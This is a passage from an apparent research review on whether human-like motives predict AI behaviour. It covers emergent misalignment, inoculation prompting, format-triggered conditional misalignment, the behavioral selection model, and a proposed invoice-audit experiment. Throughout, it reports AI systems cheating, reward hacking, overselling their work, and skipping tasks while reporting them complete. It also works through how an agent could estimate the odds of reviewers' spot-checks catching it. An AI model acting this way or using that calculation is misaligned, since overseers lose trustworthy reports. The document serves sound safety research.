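A fuller experiment would vary the history and the internal state separately. Let the history be either failures (F) or neutral text of the same length (N), and set the state to the level it normally reaches after failures (f) or after neutral text (n). If *R* is the rate of cheating, the total effect of the failures is

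*R*(F, f) − *R*(N, n) = [*R*(F, f) − *R*(F, n)] + [*R*(F, n) − *R*(N, n)]

The first bracket is the part of the effect that depends on the agent's state, and the second is the harm that failures do in other ways. Suppose an agent cheats in 40% of runs after failures and 10% after neutral text, and that resetting its state while leaving the failures in place lowers the first rate to 30%. Strain would then account for 10 points of the 30-point increase, and bad examples, distraction or a reasonable judgement that honest work will fail would account for the other 20.

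Researchers could also attribute the same failures to another agent, as Xiao and Yu did with dead-end searches. A person would probably feel less desperate about a colleague's failures than about their own. If relabelling the failures lowered both task badness and cheating, bad examples alone could not explain the drop.

### Whether the strain came from human text

Steering a trained assistant shows what a direction in its activations does now, but not how the model acquired it. Strengthening the "desperate" direction would make Claude cheat whether it had learned from novels that desperate people cheat or had learned to cheat from rewards in training.

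The emotion concepts themselves probably come from pretraining. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the same method to the base model of Gemma 2 27B, using new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. As in Claude, the emotion directions differed mainly in whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. The emotions' positions along this dimension correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found similar correlations in two other open models, Apertus-8B (0.76) and Gemma-4-E4B (0.83).

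Any model that predicts human writing well should learn that grief is unlike joy. Hollowell found part of this emotional structure even in the base model's representations of single tokens, before the model had combined them into a context. Hollowell did not test whether the directions representing emotions affect behaviour, so these results support the view that models inherit the concepts, but not that they inherit a tendency to cheat when desperate.

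Soligo and colleagues provide better evidence about a tendency. They had base and post-trained models continue reworded openings of distressed Gemma responses. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed broadly similar amounts of frustration. When the opening was still neutral, Gemma's base model expressed high frustration in 2% of continuations and its post-trained version in 6%, while the post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. Pretraining apparently gave all three model families the ability to express distress, and post-training made Gemma express it more and Qwen and OLMo less.

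It also took little further training to change this. After training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles, Gemma's rate of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the improvement extended to other kinds of question. The training also seemed to reduce negative emotion inside the model. But it did not teach Gemma to recover. A model tends to continue distress that is already in its context, whatever the source, and when the researchers started a response with extreme distress, the retrained model remained highly frustrated in 38% of its continuations.

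Reward could also strengthen the link between strain and cheating. The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* speculates that this happens even when developers prevent cheating from earning reward. Companies train models on tasks the models usually fail, because models learn the most from tasks at the edge of their ability. If a model finally succeeds while in a desperate state, training may reinforce that state along with the solution, and so make the model more inclined to cheat. The post also attributes agents' reluctance to give up to training tasks with no user they could admit defeat to. A commenter objects that an intelligent agent should try unusual methods after the usual ones fail.

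Researchers could use OLMo's published training stages to test directly where the link between desperation and cheating comes from. They could find the "desperate" direction in the base model, then strengthen it at each stage while the model continues the same record of an agent failing a coding task. If the persona selection model is right, strengthening the direction would make even the base model write more cheating into the record, because desperate characters in human text often break rules. If strengthening it increased cheating only after reinforcement learning, the link would have come from reward, even though the model learned the concept of desperation from human text.

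## What human-like motives do and do not predict

One way to predict a model's behaviour is to work out what kind of person would have acted as it did, then predict what else that person would do. If an agent cheats more when its internal activity resembles desperation, for example, it might also act like a desperate person in other ways. This method works only if traits that go together in people also go together in models.

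Marks and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning because, under the persona selection model, each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have written it.

Questionnaire results give little support for predicting a model's behaviour from human-like traits. *The Personality Illusion* gave 12 assistant models questionnaires about personality and self-control, then tested their risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Human studies suggest the direction in which each trait should affect each behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the suggested direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-235B was the only model clearly above chance, with 82% of the links in the suggested direction.

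The questionnaires may be at fault because psychologists wrote them for people, but a questionnaire written for models also predicted behaviour poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 new questions about things models do, such as refusing too often. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. A fairer test of the method would predict one behaviour from another, without asking the model to describe itself.

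### From insecure code to ill will

In 2025, Betley and colleagues came across such a case by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code and replies that contained security holes nobody had asked for. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

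The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original researchers had picked for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

A control experiment made the human interpretation more plausible. When users asked for the same kind of code for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. A programmer who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, while one who supplies them to a teacher is just being helpful. Suppose a helpful programmer would plant an undisclosed hole 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Seeing one such hole then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the user asks for the hole, and both programmers would supply it 90% of the time, the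 odds don't change.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found internal evidence for this interpretation. They produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They found a feature inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the ordinary model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some reasoning models wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy persona".

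However, the effect is less general than we would expect from the human interpretation. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained in the same way, only the two largest assistants, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. The affected models also became detectably misaligned late, after learning 93% of the coding task on average. Someone reasoning about a malicious programmer could have predicted what kind of misbehaviour would appear, but not which models would show it or when.

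### When the prompt asks for the bad behaviour

Two papers published in October 2025 turned the security-course control into a training method called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction that asks for or explains the unwanted behaviour to the training data, then leave it out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first ran a toy experiment in which they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths questions, all in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals.

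They then added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, which almost eliminated the effect. The models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code. For GPT-4.1 mini, Schreiber and Goldstein report that emergent misalignment fell from roughly 20% to 3%. The prompt's meaning mattered, since a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not.

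One of the three datasets fits the human analogy poorly. It contained only unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it made the model broadly misaligned. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives ill intent in such answers. If so, it has linked unusual tastes with ill intent, which most people would not expect to go together.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In four of the five cases tested, prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. To prevent sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond",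 though a person would take the two as the same request.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation when training its own models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and that the method protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 still oversold its work, and concluded in his post for Redwood Research that such methods had not solved the problem.

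### Malice that depends on formatting

Even when inoculation seems to work, a model can still give misaligned answers if a prompt contains a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

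Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code for a security course had passed the original tests, but they gave misaligned answers when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

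Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. People also behave differently in different company, but their ethics don't change when they are asked to format an answer as a Python string. If the Assistant has several characters, a forecaster has to know which cue brings out each one. Human psychology doesn't help with that, but the model's internal activity may. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives suppressed behaviour more strongly when the model represents that prompt similarly to the inoculation prompt.

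Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question was from the training data in the model's internal activity. The further away a question was, the less evil the model's answers to it were after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the best layer for each. Distance had no such effect when they instead told a model to play an evil character. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. This counts against the persona explanation, because bad advice should reveal the same bad character in either format.

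*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports evidence on the other side. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical answers preceded by a description of either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and recorded how the model's activity differed. During fine-tuning, blocking the few directions responsible for the difference reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But blocking the responsible directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have prevented learning more generally. In Nadaf's runs, fine-tuning on code for a security course also led to at least as much misalignment as fine-tuning on secretly insecure code, contrary to what the human interpretation predicts.

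These results are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens a bad character that was already available to the model, but ties it to situations resembling the training data. The concept of that character probably comes from human text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated the relevant features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona selection model can explain this difference, because a story about a villain is not evidence that the Assistant is a villain. The difference may also be due to the model-written phrasing.

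Calling a model "evil" is also too vague to predict how it will misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored them on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways.

### Predicting motives from what training rewards

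In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out a rival method in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They start from the training process and ask which motives would lead a model to act in ways that increase those motives' influence on its later behaviour. They define a motive by the model's behaviour rather than its inner workings, as a tendency to choose whatever seems likely to bring about a certain result.

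They describe three kinds of motive that would do as well as possible in training:

- Fitness-seekers want to keep their influence on the model's behaviour, or want something that directly leads to it, such as high reward.
- Schemers want something that this influence makes possible, such as long-term power, so they behave well in training in order to get it.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing a grader, that together earn high reward.

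The motive that developers intend is usually none of these, because a flawed reward sometimes pays more for something else.

Suppose a coding agent earns reward for every test its code passes, and a few of the tests are wrong. A motive to write correct code and a motive to pass every test earn the same reward on sound tests, but the motive to pass tests earns more on the wrong ones. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the result to Bayesian updating, in which both the starting point and the later evidence count. Say that pretraining makes the motive to write correct code nine times as influential at first, and that each wrong test shifts the odds by 10% towards the motive to pass tests. After *n* wrong tests, the odds in favour of passing tests are

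(1/9) × 1.1^*n*

The two motives are about equally likely after 23 wrong tests, and after 50 the odds are 13 to 1 in favour of passing tests. The prediction is that such an agent will knowingly write bad code to satisfy a bad test. The odds would not change if the agent never wrote such code in training, because there would be nothing to reinforce. They would also stay the same if the training prompt told the agent to pass every test, right or wrong, because an agent that only followed instructions would then earn full reward.

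That last case is inoculation prompting explained without reference to character, so inoculation's success doesn't show which method is better. Emergent misalignment is harder for the selection model to explain, because training on insecure code never rewarded praise for Nazis. Mallen and Shlegeris would have to attribute that praise to the starting odds, which they think depend partly on pretraining. The two methods are therefore less opposed than they seem, since human analogy is a way to estimate the starting odds and the selection model describes how reward changes them.

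*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, emphasises that motives that produce the same behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour afterwards. For example, if developers credibly offer high reward for doing something harmful, a model that wants reward will accept, but one that wants lasting influence will refuse because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it.

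The selection model leaves out how a language model's motives might change as it reflects on them, which, according to the follow-up, could be the most important influence. It also works poorly if the order of events in training matters, for example if an early penalty stops a language model from ever trying a high-reward trick again.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that a small amount of reinforcement learning mostly brings out a persona the base model already has. Enough training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, could instead create a new agent with its own long-term goals. Human analogy would then become less reliable as agents became more capable.

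### How alien the motives might be

Greenblatt writes that he would consider a colleague "pathologically dishonest" if they oversold and cheated as much as Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did in his experience. But he adds that the correlations found among people need not hold for AIs. We would expect a person like that to lie about other things too, whereas a model may have learned only that omissions go unpunished on certain kinds of task.

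Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, objects more broadly to "unconditional anthropomorphism", the assumption that any sufficiently capable system must resemble an animal. Animals evolved as single bodies that had to survive to reproduce, and AI systems don't have to work that way. This is a good argument against assuming that all AI will have human-like drives, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that a model trained to predict human writing may have picked up some of them.

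Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* summarises the argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training leaves an AI with a complicated mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward, and that the world that would best satisfy those drives contains almost nothing people value. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so they conclude that building one with anything like current methods would be catastrophic.

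In November 2025, Carlsmith questioned the claim that these drives must be so strange. He argued that human motives could not evolve to aim directly at reproductive success because our ancestors had no concept of it, whereas language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are before post-training begins. He also pointed out that when current models misbehave, it is mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task. He complained that pessimists count strange behaviour as evidence for their view but don't count good behaviour in new situations against it.

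Carlsmith's main reply is that safe motives need not be human-like. He accepts that current methods can't produce the almost perfect values an AI would need to optimise the whole future without correction, but an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power doesn't need values nearly that good. It could refuse for reasons no person would recognise, as long as it did so in every dangerous situation it met. He compares this to image classifiers, which are reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes no human would.

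An AI's motives can be safe even if its behavior is hard to predict. Carlsmith says that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will act in new situations, and that relying on them in AIs smarter than us would be extremely dangerous. His argument lowers the standard that motives have to meet, but it doesn't provide a better way to check whether a particular model meets it.

### Auditing 600 invoices

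An agent might have to check 600 supplier invoices against contracts and delivery notes and report every overcharge. The work is long and dull, and the reviewer who reads the report will recheck only ten invoices.

The human analogy's prediction depends on which human we choose. A bored clerk would start carefully, skim the later invoices and say that all 600 had been checked. A conscientious auditor, which is closer to what developers want the Assistant to be, would read every one. The clerk seems a better guess, because models tend to choose shorter lists when the work is tedious and Opus 4.5 often left parts of large tasks undone. But that guess is based on evidence about models, not on what we know about people.

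The selection model predicts that the agent will skip whatever graders failed to notice in training. A fitness-seeker would also work out the odds of being caught in this particular audit. If it skips 60 invoices and the reviewer picks ten at random, the chance that at least one skipped invoice is among them is about

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

If the reviewer always rechecks the first ten, the agent can do those properly and safely skip the rest. A kludge might repeat the shortcuts that worked in training without making this calculation. A schemer would probably do a careful audit, because a poor one might get it replaced.

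The bored clerk and the agent that wants to look successful would therefore hand in similar work, with gaps where nobody is likely to look and a report that hides them. Finding those gaps would not tell us which prediction was right for the right reason. Changing the audit would be more informative:

| Change to the audit | Bored clerk | Agent that wants to look successful |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer picks ten invoices at random instead of taking the first ten | Skips fewer | Skips fewer |
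| The invoices are more varied and interesting, with the same checks | Skips fewer | Skips as many |
| The overcharges harm a children's hospital, with the same checks | Skips fewer | Skips as many |

To settle the question, researchers could measure the effect of dullness while keeping the chance of detection the same. They could prepare two sets of invoices of equal length, one repetitive and one varied, and first confirm that the agent finds the same number of overcharges in both when software makes it work through every file. They would then let the agent work freely and compare the share of invoices it skipped in each set.

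If the agent skipped more of the repetitive invoices than of the others, the bored clerk comparison would have predicted its behavior better. A possible confound is that developers may have checked dull work less carefully in training. The training experiment proposed for early stopping, in which some copies of a model have all their work checked, would remove this confound. If the agent skipped equal shares of both sets, but fewer when the reviewer chose at random, the selection model would have predicted better. If it read all 600 invoices in every condition, it would fit both the conscientious auditor and the schemer, and this experiment could not distinguish them.

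To measure success, the researchers should plant a known number of overcharges, count how many the agent finds, and log which files it opens. They need both measures because an agent can open a file without checking it. They should not rely on the agent's own report, because in Greenblatt's experience, runs that cheated could look better to an AI reviewer than runs that had achieved more.

### What to vary in a test

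*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most methods for studying personas describe behaviour without collecting evidence that could separate one motive from another. The invoice audit could provide some of that evidence if researchers varied three things independently.

One variable to test is persona. The agent could work as the ordinary Assistant, as a meticulous auditor and as a careless clerk. If the ordinary Assistant skipped invoices in the same pattern as the careless clerk, that would support the human analogy. If the instruction to be meticulous changed the tone of the report but not the number of files the agent read, persona would be a poor predictor of its work.

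The experiment could also vary the work history. Some runs could begin halfway through the audit, after 300 careful checks or 300 careless ones, and the prompt could attribute those checks either to the agent or to a predecessor. An agent that copied the earlier standard regardless of who had done the work would be continuing a pattern in its context.

Researchers should also vary the stakes they describe to the agent, and separate harm to other people, such as a hospital closing because of mistakes, from consequences for the agent, such as a lower score. Three personas, four histories and four combinations of stakes make 48 conditions, or 960 runs at 20 runs each. Varying the format of the documents too, as the results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest researchers should, would double the number of runs.

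At the end of each run, the researchers could ask the agent which invoices it skipped and check its answer against the log, to see how far to trust its account of its work. They should also report skipped files, missed overcharges and false claims separately, because an agent that skips 100 invoices and lists them needs different supervision from one that skips 20 and reports a complete audit.
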